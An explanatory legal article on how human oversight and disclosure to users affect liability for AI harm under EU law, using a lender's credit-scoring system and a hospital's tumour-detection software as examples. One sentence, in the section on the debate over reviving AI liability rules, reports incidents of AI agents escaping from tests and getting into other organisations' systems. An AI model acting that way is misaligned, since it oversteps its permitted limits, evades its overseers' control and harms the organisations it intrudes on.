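# Human oversight and disclosure to users as ways to reduce liability for AI systems under EU law

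## Who can be held liable for AI harm in the EU, and why oversight and disclosure are said to help

Several EU and national laws determine who is liable, meaning who must pay and to whom, when an artificial intelligence system causes harm in the European Union. The EU's best-known AI statute, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), regulates how companies build and use AI and lets authorities fine those that break its rules, but it gives an injured person no right to compensation. An injured person has to sue for compensation under other law, much of which predates AI.

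Companies often hear that human oversight and disclosure to users will lower their risk of losing a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. Human oversight means that a person can understand, check, override or stop the AI system. Disclosure to users means telling people outside the company that AI is involved, what it does and where it may fail. (Lawyers also use "disclosure" to mean handing over evidence in court.) How much either measure helps depends on who is suing whom, and under which law.

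### A lender and its AI system

For example, a lender might buy an AI system with two parts from a software company. One part scores loan applicants and recommends approval or refusal. The other is a chatbot that answers customers' questions about rates and fees.

The software company is the provider, the AI Act's word for a company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The lender is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority in its professional work. Applicants and customers are the end users, including applicants who never use the system themselves and only receive its decision. The reviewer is the loan officer the lender appoints to check the system's recommendations. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a lender that puts its own name on the screening system, or substantially modifies it, takes on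 the provider's duties.

Suppose three things go wrong. The screening system misreads an income figure, so the lender refuses a creditworthy applicant and she loses the flat she was about to buy. The chatbot tells a customer that he can repay early without a fee, and he is charged one when he does. The chatbot also falsely tells someone that a local builder is insolvent.

### The routes to compensation, and the fines

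No single EU law covers all three. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and lawmakers were still split in October over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). That leaves four routes: national fault-based law, product liability, data protection law, and claims over what an AI system tells people, which rest on consumer law or personality-rights law.

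National fault-based law requires the claimant to show that the defendant acted without due care. The refused applicant can bring such a claim against the lender, or against the provider if it was careless in developing the software, but countries differ on how far they compensate purely financial loss.

The revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) creates strict liability, which does not depend on whether the defendant was careful. A person can sue the manufacturer of a defective product for injury, damage to property or loss of privately used data, and the directive now counts software as a product. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that manufacturers expressly include AI providers, but considers that a business does not become a manufacturer merely by using AI internally. Under certain conditions, the claimant can also sue importers, suppliers,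 fulfilment companies and online platforms, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*.

This route has a gap that matters a good deal for the lender. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. A refused loan mostly causes financial loss, so the directive would do little for the applicant unless she had also suffered another harm, such as a medically recognised psychological injury. If the provider had sold software that guides a surgical robot, the directive would be the obvious basis for a claim.

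Data protection law is more promising for her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people claim compensation from a company that handles their personal data unlawfully, for distress as well as financial loss. It also restricts letting a machine alone make decisions that seriously affect a person, such as refusing a loan.

The other two victims would claim over what the chatbot told people. The customer with the surprise bill has a claim against the lender under consumer and ordinary contract law. The builder can rely on personality-rights law, the national rules that protect reputation and private life, to demand an end to the falsehood, and in some cases damages, from whichever company the court holds responsible.

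Fines are separate from damages because they go to the public purse rather than to the victim. Data protection authorities can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover for the most serious breaches of the GDPR. For breaches of the AI Act's oversight and transparency duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover. The higher figure applies in both cases, except that smaller companies face the lower one under the AI Act. A company can be fined without owing anyone damages, and it may still owe damages even if it fully complies with the AI Act.

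### What Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for high-risk AI systems, those in categories such as recruitment, medical devices and credit. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example, so the lender's screening system is high-risk. The Act exempts some systems in these categories, including those that only do preparatory work for a human decision, but it never exempts a system that profiles individuals, as credit scoring does. The lender's system therefore remains high-risk even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The chatbot is not high-risk if it only answers general questions, though Article 50 requires that people be told they are talking to a machine.

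Article 14 is about design and falls on the provider. A high-risk system must be one that people can effectively oversee while it is in use, and the purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The article goes on to list what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
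- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's output when they should have questioned it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, leave them for the deployer to carry out, or do some of each. The measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. A screen that shows the loan officer only the word "refuse" and a button marked "confirm" would be hard to defend under this article. The officer needs some way to see what led to the score and a workable way to reverse the result.

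Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, here the lender. The lender must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The authority requirement is demanding, since a loan officer who can spot a bad refusal but needs three signatures to overturn it arguably does not meet it. The lender must also monitor the system, although a bank that complies with the internal governance rules of financial services law automatically satisfies this duty. It must keep the system's logs, normally for at least six months. The article is better known for oversight, but it also requires disclosure, as the lender must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help make them.

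Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a person be able to intervene, and Article 26 requires that this person be competent to do so. Neither requires a lender to have a person approve each decision, and neither mentions compensation. A lender that complies with both is not immune from claims, and any benefit it gets in court must come from the law on which the claimant relies.

### Which rules apply, and from when

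The high-risk duties do not bind the lender yet. They were due to apply to systems like its screening tool on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to its preamble, this was because the technical standards that providers need to show compliance were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory structures. The EU published the regulation on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later. The table below combines the old and new AI Act dates, as listed by the law firm Cooley, with the dates for product liability.

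| Rules | Original date | Date now | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | The chatbot |
| AI Act: high-risk duties for stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | The screening system |
| AI Act: high-risk duties for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Neither part |
| Product Liability Directive: deadline for national laws | 9 December 2026 | Unchanged | Both parts, if put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026 |

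The lender may have even longer than the table suggests. Cooley points to a grace period in Article 111(2), under which a provider that lawfully put a type and model on the market before the new date can supply further units without the high-risk duties as long as the design stays materially the same. A screening system bought in 2026 could therefore remain outside Articles 14 and 26 after December 2027. Providers often rework AI software, though, so it is unclear how many systems will stay exempt.

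In the meantime, Article 4 of the AI Act requires providers and deployers only to take measures that support "AI literacy" among their staff. Until July, they had to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of it. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the new duty means documenting training in practice, but not certifying anyone's competence, and the stricter rules for deployers of high-risk systems in Article 26(2) remain. Enforcement of the parts of the Act that already apply began on 2 August (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026).

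Product liability follows a different timetable because a directive needs a national law to put it into effect. All 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass one. The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and older products stay under the old rules. The original text said 9 December, which would have left it unclear which rules applied to products launched that day. The European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date on 7 May.

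Many states will miss the deadline. Less than four months before it, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had put the directive into national law: Hungary, whose parliament acted in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia, which followed in the summer of 2026. Twelve had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps. The firm found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

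Germany has since completed its legislation as well. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced the Bundestag's vote for 8 October, and Januschewsky reports that the act passed that day and was promulgated in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October. Januschewsky is a blogger who builds software, not an official source, so the promulgation date is worth checking against the Gazette itself. But Nicolas also reports that the act passed in October, with effect from 9 December, and no source contradicts this. In Austria, the justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October and consultation closed on 12 November, but Januschewsky had found no government bill as of 4 December.

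If a member state is late in transposing the directive, an injured person there cannot rely on it directly against a private company. Courts there will keep applying the existing product liability law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. The delay may spare some providers for a while, but it is a poor basis for planning, because the directive leaves member states little room to depart from its content and laws passed late should be much the same as those already in force elsewhere.

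### The advice at its strongest

Trade bodies and law firms have been busy telling companies how to prepare. In October the German digital industry association Bitkom published a guide on recognising, managing and covering AI risks, which *Wer haftet, wenn KI einen Fehler macht?* (2026) announced with the example of an AI system that triggers a faulty payment. The case for oversight and disclosure as protection against liability usually arrives as one piece of common sense. It is really six claims:

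1. Oversight prevents harm.
2. Oversight proves due care.
3. Oversight takes a decision out of the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.
4. Oversight produces evidence.
5. Disclosure corrects people's expectations.
6. Disclosure satisfies legal duties to inform.

Human oversight is said to reduce liability by preventing harm, which is an empirical claim with legal consequences. For example, an experienced loan officer might notice that an applicant's income figure is missing a digit, check the payslip and approve the loan. If the same fault appeared in forty files, the officer would stop the system. If oversight reliably prevented harm, it would be the best protection against liability because it would help under every legal route. An applicant who got her loan has no loss to sue over, whether liability would have been strict or fault-based.

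The claim about due care concerns only liability. In a fault-based case, the court asks what a careful business would have done. A business can point to Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, which describe competent, trained reviewers with the authority to intervene. A lender that appoints such reviewers in 2026, more than a year before the Act requires it to, can argue that it did more than the law required. It can make this argument even if the reviewer missed the error and the applicant lost her flat.

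Avoiding the rules on automated decisions is also a way to limit liability and fines. The rules cover only decisions based solely on automated processing, so they do not apply if a loan officer really makes the decision and treats an automated score as one input among several. This may not help the applicant, since a person can also refuse a good application.

A lender may have to explain a refusal years after it happened, so it needs logs that record what the system recommended and reviewer's notes that record why a person agreed. Reed Smith urges companies to find out where they keep their testing, safety and software-update records and how quickly they could collect and explain them, because courts will be able to order companies to produce them in product liability cases. The firm adds that compliance with mandatory safety requirements can directly affect whether a product counts as defective.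 These records don't help the applicant on the day of the refusal, but a lender that studies its logs may wrongly refuse fewer people later.

Disclosure is harder to classify because correcting users' expectations can affect both harm and liability. Suppose the chatbot displays a notice saying that it is automated, that it can be wrong about fees and that the contract governs. The customer may then check the contract before repaying early, and so avoid a surprise bill and any harm. Or he may ignore the notice, pay the fee and sue, and the lender can argue that he had no good reason to rely on the chatbot's answer. The builder is in a worse position because he never saw the notice and the false statement was about him.

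Meeting duties to inform mainly protects against fines. A lender that tells customers they are talking to a machine, and tells applicants that a system helped to score them, removes one ground on which a regulator could act and one breach that a claimant could cite. These disclosures do not correct the chatbot's wrong answer about the fee.

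## How human oversight affects claims based on fault

A human reviewer should protect the lender more in a fault claim than in any other kind of claim, because the lender is liable only if it, or someone it answers for, was careless. The refused applicant generally has to show that the lender owed her some care, that it failed to take that care, and that this failure caused a loss the law compensates. German and French law differ enough on these points to change the result.

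### Duty: what the lender owes her

Article 1240 of the French Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to another person to compensate them, including for financial loss. Germany's general rule, § 823(1) of its Civil Code (BGB), protects only life, body, health, freedom, property and similar rights. The applicant never owned the flat and lost only money and an opportunity, so she has no claim under § 823(1), however careless the lender was. She could instead rely on §§ 241(2) and 311(2) BGB, which require people negotiating a contract to take account of each other's interests, including financial ones.

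In both France and Germany, the applicant also faces the lender's freedom to refuse credit. France's Court of Cassation held in 2006 that a bank with no earlier commitment may refuse credit at its discretion and need not give reasons. German law likewise starts from freedom of contract. If the lender had already approved her loan in principle, subject to a check of her income, she can argue that it had to carry out the check with reasonable care. Without a fact like this, her claim may well fail before a court considers human oversight.

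Appointing a human reviewer does not remove a duty of care and may strengthen it. If a lender's website promises that a loan officer looks at every refusal, a rejected applicant can hold the lender to that promise.

### Breach: what a careful lender does

German courts ask what care ordinary dealings require, and French courts ask what a reasonable person would have done. Neither test specifies how to supervise scoring software. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which the Commission had convened, proposed three duties for whoever runs such technology: to choose the right system for the task and the available skills, to monitor it, and to maintain it. In one of its examples, a retailer's delivery drone falls on a passer-by during a storm the retailer could have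 foreseen, and the retailer is at fault for not having stopped the flights.

Human review mainly helps with the duty to monitor an AI system. If a trained loan officer had the applicant's payslip on screen and the power to reverse the score, the lender has good evidence that it organised its business carefully. But the lender must also choose the system carefully. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk AI agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. If a lender bought such an agent to screen loans, having an officer review its output would not make the purchase careful.

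The records can also count against the lender. Suppose its logs show an officer confirming 300 refusals in an eight-hour day, about one every hundred seconds, and never reversing any. This would suggest to a court that the lender knew it needed a check but settled for a nominal one.

Even good supervision may reduce liability less than the lender hopes. According to the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, courts in many countries have raised the duty of care so high that fault-based liability is hard to tell apart from strict liability.

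### Causation and damage

The applicant must show that proper care would have changed the outcome. If her payslip was in the file, an attentive officer could have caught the missing digit, although experiments on automation bias suggest that many would not. If the lender never asked for a payslip, the officer had nothing to check the figure against, and the fault lies in the procedure. If her existing debts would have led to a refusal anyway, her claim fails.

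Human review can make causation easier to prove. An applicant who is refused a loan can ask why the loan officer signed the refusal, instead of having to reconstruct how the software reached that result from her payslip. Review may therefore reduce the number of wrongful refusals while making the remaining ones easier to blame on the lender.

French and German courts also measure her loss differently. French courts compensate a lost chance in proportion to its likelihood. If losing the flat cost her €20,000 and the court finds a 70% chance that she would otherwise have got the loan and completed the purchase, it would award €14,000. In Germany, a claim over failed negotiations usually covers only what she spent in reliance on them, such as a surveyor's fee.

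Quick human review can prevent the loss altogether if an officer corrects the income figure while the flat is still for sale. If the lender offers such a review and the applicant ignores it, a German court can reduce her damages for failing to limit her own loss (§ 254 BGB). French courts impose no such duty on the victim of a tort, so an offer of review that she ignored does not help the lender there.

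### Burden of proof

Under Article 1240 the applicant has to prove fault. In a German pre-contractual claim she has to prove that the lender breached its duty, but under § 280(1) the lender then has to show that it was not at fault. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies lists Bulgaria, Estonia, Hungary and Slovakia as presuming fault in tort generally, while Czech law presumes negligence once the defendant has broken a legal obligation.

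Oversight records help the lender most where it carries this burden, because they are its defence. Where the applicant carries it, she needs the records more than the lender does, and a French court can order a company to hand over evidence before trial. The records would help the lender if they show that the officer compared the payslip and gave a reason, but would help the applicant if the field for these notes is blank.

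Deleting the notes, or never making any, is a poor way to reduce liability. The expert group recommended that courts presume the facts that the missing logs would have proved, unless the defendant shows otherwise. That was only a recommendation, but a judge who is free to weigh the evidence may draw a similar conclusion without it.

### The AI Act as a measure of care

A German court might treat Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act as a protective statute, meaning one passed to protect particular people from particular harms, as well as using them as evidence of due care. Culpable breach of a protective statute is a separate tort under § 823(2), and it can cover purely financial loss if the statute aims to prevent such loss. French courts don't need a separate category because they ordinarily treat the breach of a legal duty as a fault.

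It is unclear whether the oversight articles protect loan applicants from financial loss. The Act's preamble supports the applicant's case, since one reason it gives for treating credit scoring as high-risk is that it determines people's access to money and to essentials such as housing. But Article 14 itself refers to health, safety and fundamental rights, not financial loss. German courts also consider whether a private claim would fit the liability system as a whole, and damages for a refused loan are hard to reconcile with a lender's freedom not to lend.

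The closest precedent comes from the diesel scandal. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had refused to treat EU vehicle-approval rules as protecting car buyers' financial interests. In March 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that the rules do protect the individual buyer of a car with an unlawful defeat device. Three months later the German court allowed buyers to claim damages of 5% to 15% of the purchase price, even where the manufacturer had only been negligent. The loan applicant could ask a court to read the AI Act the same way. But the EU court relied on the certificate of conformity that a manufacturer issues for each car and the buyer receives, and a loan applicant receives nothing comparable.

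The applicant cannot use Article 26 as a protective statute until 2 December 2027 at the earliest, because nobody can breach it before it applies. It already carries some weight as evidence of good practice. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies considered industry standards weaker in court than legal requirements, though still relevant, and a duty that lawmakers have enacted but postponed probably falls between the two. The lender can argue that lawmakers chose not to demand this level of supervision yet. The applicant can reply that they postponed it because technical standards were late, not because they now thought supervision unnecessary. Her reply is stronger where the measure is simple enough not to need a European standard, such as showing her payslip on the officer's screen.

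Even after that date, a court can find that a careful lender would have done more than the Act requires.

### When the reviewer is the careless one

Now suppose the lender did everything right. It bought suitable software, trained its loan officer and gave the officer real authority. But the officer is in a hurry and confirms the refusal without opening the payslip.

In France the lender is liable, because Article 1242 makes employers answer for faults their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer hired and trained them carefully. In Germany, liability depends on the kind of claim. In tort, § 831 lets an employer avoid liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully, or that the loss would have happened anyway. A lender can therefore benefit from carefully supervising the officer who oversees the AI system. But the applicant's best German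 claim is pre-contractual, and there § 278 treats the officer's fault as the lender's own and doesn't allow these defences.

The rules in other countries differ just as much. Austria makes a principal liable in tort for a helper only if the helper is unfit for the job or the principal knows the helper is dangerous, according to the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, whereas Poland makes employers strictly liable for the culpable acts of their subordinates.

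A lender that appoints a reviewer may be liable for the reviewer's mistakes. The reviewer's knowledge also counts as the lender's. If the reviewer notices in March that the software is dropping digits, and the lender keeps using it until June, the lender will struggle to deny fault for the applications refused in between. A lender with no reviewer might be able to argue that it did not know about the error.

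The risk of being liable for a human overseer's mistakes is a poor reason to do without one. Failing to monitor the system can itself be a breach, and oversight can let a lender discover a fault and stop the software sooner. The expert group also recommended that a business using autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be liable for it as it would be for the helper, which would have removed the advantage of having no human to blame. In its example, a surgical robot injures a patient through an unforeseeable malfunction, and the hospital is liable even though it complied with every duty of care.

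Existing law does not clearly go that far. Vicarious liability in many countries requires the helper to have misbehaved, and it is unclear what counts as misbehaviour by software. The group suggested holding the machine to the standard for a human helper until machines outperform people. After that, it would be compared with similar technology the business could have been expected to use. As AI improves, this test would become demanding for a lender with an old scoring system, regardless of who supervised the system.

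### From a duty to monitor to a presumption of causation

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation on liability for AI, and attached a draft that turned the expert group's duties into a defence. The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the summary *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2020). The draft was aimed at businesses that control the risk of running an AI system and benefit from running it, which would include the lender (European Parliament, 2020).

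For ordinary AI, a business could escape liability by proving due diligence, which meant showing that it had selected a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it, and regularly installed all available updates. Under the preamble, a court was to presume due care during operation if the business had actually and regularly monitored the system and told the manufacturer about possible irregularities.

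The proposal came closer than any other EU proposal to making the usual advice about oversight part of liability law, but monitoring alone was not enough. A lender that missed a software update would have failed the test even if it had an excellent reviewer.

For high-risk AI, the draft ruled the defence out. The business would have been strictly liable even if it had exercised due diligence, unless the harm was caused by force majeure (an extraordinary outside event). In exchange, the draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or for serious non-material harm that led to economic loss. A human reviewer could still have saved the business money by preventing accidents, but would not have helped it defend a claim.

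The lender's screening system might have fallen outside this regime, because Parliament defined high risk by a system's potential, when operating autonomously, to cause harm at random and beyond what people could reasonably expect. That definition fits a delivery robot on a pavement better than credit scoring, which the AI Act later put on its own high-risk list.

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was more modest. The proposal left national law to decide what counts as fault and made only certain things easier to prove. Article 4 concerned the link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system produced. A court was to presume this link if three conditions held:

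- the defendant had breached a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred;
- the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, or its failure to produce one;
- the claimant had proved that this output or failure caused the damage.

Failed oversight could satisfy the first condition. A provider of a high-risk system would meet it by designing a system that people could not effectively oversee, or by breaching the AI Act's transparency requirements. Those requirements, in Article 13, concern what the provider tells the deployer, so telling loan applicants about the AI would not have satisfied them. A deployer would meet the condition by not following the instructions on use and monitoring, or by not suspending the system when it should have. The defendant could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that its fault could not have caused the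 damage.

Poor oversight would therefore have made a claim easier to win, though a defendant with good oversight could still have been liable. The proposal also gave defendants reasons to disclose evidence. For high-risk AI systems, the presumption would not have applied if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. A defendant that disobeyed a court order to hand over evidence would have been presumed to have breached its duty of care.

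In the loan case, whether Article 4 would have helped the applicant depends on whether the lender's failure came before or after the software produced the refusal. If the instructions told the lender to suspend the software after repeated misreadings and the lender kept using it, that failure came before the refusal and plausibly influenced it. But an officer who confirms a refusal without reading it acts after the software has produced it. That carelessness cannot have influenced the output, so the presumption would not have helped the applicant.

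Recital 15 in the proposal's preamble excluded damage that follows from a person's assessment and act when the AI system only gave information or advice that the person took into account. The European Commission saw no need to cover such damage because it can be traced to the person, so causation is no harder to prove than in a case without AI.

If a loan officer had made the final decision, the lender could have argued that the new presumptions did not apply. It would still have been liable for any fault by the officer under ordinary national law.

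Botero Arcila, in *AI Liability in Europe*, objects that the recital oversimplifies how people work with AI. People often defer to a machine, and some cannot take effective control when it hands over to them. She warns that the rule could lead designers to give people apparent control even where a more automated system would be safer. The recital can fairly be read to exclude rubber-stamping, on the ground that it is not a human assessment, but it offered no test for telling the two apart. The claimant would have had to use the lender's internal records to prove that the review was a sham before she got any help with proof.

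### The withdrawal and the attempt to bring the rules back

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, as part of a drive to simplify EU rules.

Claimants may not have lost much when the directive was withdrawn. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, argued that the presumption offered them little compared with what they had to prove to obtain it. He expected national courts to rely on familiar rules instead. He examined four options and considered keeping the directive as it stood worse than withdrawing it, because it would obstruct better legislation later. He preferred strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator liable to the victim. But he also predicted that member states would adopt different rules after a withdrawal. That is the main drawback for a company trying to judge how much its human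 reviewers will help its defence, because a supervision policy that persuades a German judge under § 831 has no equivalent effect in France.

The European Parliament returned to the argument on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, and that Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended the withdrawal.

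The split does not follow party lines exactly. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, named Axel Voss among the members who see gaps in the law. Voss belongs to the same centre-right group as Kokalari.

The AI Act does not compensate anyone, which weakens Kokalari's argument. But those who want new rules are not mainly concerned with loan officers. Recent incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests and got into other organisations' systems have driven much of the debate, and the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants an act that covers testing and development. A new proposal could differ greatly from the 2022 text, so a company would be unwise to design its oversight around that text's Article 4 or recital 15.

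### Who pays in the end

If the applicant wins against the lender, the lender may try to recover some of the money from the provider or the loan officer, which lawyers call recourse. Recourse does not reduce what the applicant receives, but it can determine whether oversight was a good investment for the company that paid for it.

| Question | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|
| Can the applicant sue the loan officer personally? | In principle, but rarely for purely financial loss | No, if the officer stayed within the job, except for an intentional crime |
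| Can the lender recover from the officer? | Not for slight negligence, partly for ordinary negligence, usually in full for gross negligence or intent | Only if the officer meant to harm the employer |
| How do a liable lender and provider share the cost? | According to how far each caused the loss and was at fault | Usually according to how serious each one's fault was |

The lender and the provider may disagree mainly about the quality of the oversight arrangement. The provider will argue that the officer should have noticed the missing digit. The lender will reply that the software misread the payslip and that the screen never displayed the original. Once it applies, Article 14 of the AI Act supports the lender, because it makes the provider responsible for ensuring that people can oversee the system effectively. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies made a similar point about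 an airline whose pilots must sometimes switch off an AI component of the autopilot. The airline must train its pilots, but the manufacturer must first alert the airline to the risk.

Parliament's 2020 draft would have divided the cost between businesses according to how much control each had over the risk, but only after the victim had received full compensation. Under that rule, a lender that insisted on more control over the system might have paid a larger share. Today the contract between provider and lender often determines how they divide the cost. A clause that makes the lender responsible for checking every output may shift the cost to the lender, subject to the law on unfair terms, but it does not bind the applicant, who is not a party to the contract.

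*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, makes a more basic criticism of the reviewer's position. It compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver in a crash. The operator's role protects the technology and its makers, because the blame falls on the nearest person, who may have had little control. Elish's cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. The legal scholar Melanie Fink makes a related point about human oversight under the AI Act, describing the reviewer as a "liability sponge" who takes on responsibility for failures that began elsewhere.

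Botero Arcila cites American research finding that courts tend to place liability for automated systems on the human in the loop rather than on the company that designed or deployed the system. She considers this a mistake by liability law's own standards, because it gives the incentive to prevent harm to someone who may be unable to prevent it.

For an employed loan officer in Germany or France, the criticism is more convincing about blame than about money, as the table shows. French law protects the officer from claims by the applicant and, almost always, by the employer. A German officer who has to pay a third party can generally require the employer to cover whatever part the employer could not have recovered from the officer. Article 26 of the AI Act adds a safeguard, at least on paper, by setting requirements for how the deployer equips reviewers. If the lender gave the officer a hundred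 seconds per file, the officer's mistake is evidence of the lender's own fault.

None of this protects the officer from dismissal or prosecution. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors did not charge the company. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over when necessary, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

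The employment rules also do not apply to everyone who reviews AI output. A freelance underwriter whom the lender pays by the file generally cannot rely on them, and may have agreed by contract to cover the lender's losses.

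## How oversight and warnings affect strict product liability

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires the injured person to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A manufacturer therefore cannot defeat a claim by showing that it was careful or that its customer supervised the product well. Human oversight and warnings matter only where they affect whether the product is defective, what the claimant can prove, or how much of the loss she bears.

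A refused loan rarely leads to a product liability claim, so this section uses a hospital as its example instead of a lender. Suppose the hospital buys AI software that marks suspicious spots on chest scans. The software misses a small tumour, and so does the radiologist who checks the scan. Another doctor finds the cancer a year later, when it is harder to treat.

### Who is liable, and for what damage

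The software's provider is liable as its manufacturer, whether the hospital installs the software or uses it over the internet. Even a company that wrote none of the code counts as the manufacturer if it has someone else develop the software or sells it under its own name or trademark.

The same applies to a company that substantially modifies the software outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. For AI systems, *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* (Ebers, Gsell and colleagues, 2025) uses the AI Act's definition, under which a change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it when first assessing the system's conformity with the law and it affects that conformity. A hospital that retrains the scan software to look for a different disease could well be making a substantial change, but adjusting a sensitivity setting within the range the provider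 allows should not count as one. Whoever made the change avoids liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the change did not affect.

An ordinary deployer, such as a hospital that buys the software and uses it as supplied, is usually not a defendant because it is not the manufacturer, importer or distributor. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the EU considered the case of a boy burned during surgery in Besançon by a heated mattress with a faulty temperature control. The court held that the old directive did not cover the hospital, which had only used the mattress to provide a service, so France was free to make the hospital liable without fault under its own law. A deployer should therefore check national law before relying on the directive. Ebers and colleagues regret that the new text still does not clearly settle how it relates to wider national claims.

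A hospital that builds its own scan software counts as a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use.

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the loss or corruption of data not used for work, and damage to property other than the product itself and property used only for work. It covers financial loss that results from any of these. If the patient loses a year's earnings because of the late treatment, she can claim them from the provider.

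Pure financial loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability under the directive on their own. If a recruitment system rejects women more often than equally qualified men, the directive gives those women no claim, however badly the employer supervised the system. It also doesn't help bank customers who lose money through an AI agent. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear such losses themselves.

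### How oversight enters the test of defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people may expect, or less safe than EU or national law requires. The court asks what the public at large may expect, not what this patient expected or what the hospital agreed to. It considers all the circumstances, and several of them bear on oversight:

- the product's design, presentation and instructions;
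- its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse;
- the effect of any ability to go on learning after sale;
- relevant product safety requirements, such as those in the AI Act;
- the specific needs of its intended users.

The scan software's design includes the radiologist's display. A display that shows the whole scan beside the software's marks lets the radiologist look for what the software missed. But if the software removes "clear" scans from the queue, nobody reviews the scans it wrongly cleared.

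A missed tumour does not by itself prove that detection software is defective. Software that works exactly as designed might find 95 of every 100 tumours, and the patient's tumour may be one of the other five. She has to show that the software did worse than people are entitled to expect, for example because it performs badly on images from a common type of scanner.

Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Explainability matters* that a provider could dispute whether diagnostic software that overlooks a lesion is defective at all, because the test for defectiveness concerns safety rather than performance. But Article 7 also lists the failure of a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage. The preamble's example is a smoke alarm, which does not cause the fire it fails to detect. Cancer-detection software is similar enough that the provider's argument probably won't defeat many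 claims.

A provider might also argue that its software only supplies information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because its health column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. Ebers and colleagues distinguish diagnostic software from a newspaper, which only carries information, because the software produces a result from the patient's own data. In their view, the software can be defective if that result falls short of the safety people may expect.

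### Why a warning is not enough

The provider might print a notice on every result saying that the software may miss tumours and that a radiologist must check each scan. Under recital 31 of the directive, warnings and other information cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. The reason is that Article 7 sets a public standard, and the public includes the patient, who never saw the notice.

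Instructions can still help if they give the radiologist useful information. A provider that tested its software only on adults can address the risk of errors on children's scans by disclosing this limit and making the software reject those scans. A general warning that AI makes mistakes does not help the radiologist find a particular mistake.

A general reminder is also weak because manufacturers have to allow for inattentive users. Recital 31 treats some misuse as foreseeable, such as misuse by a machine operator who loses concentration. A radiologist with automation bias is in a similar position. According to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. That paper is about pathologists who examine bone marrow, but a provider that sells to radiology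 departments would struggle to argue that these conditions were unforeseeable there.

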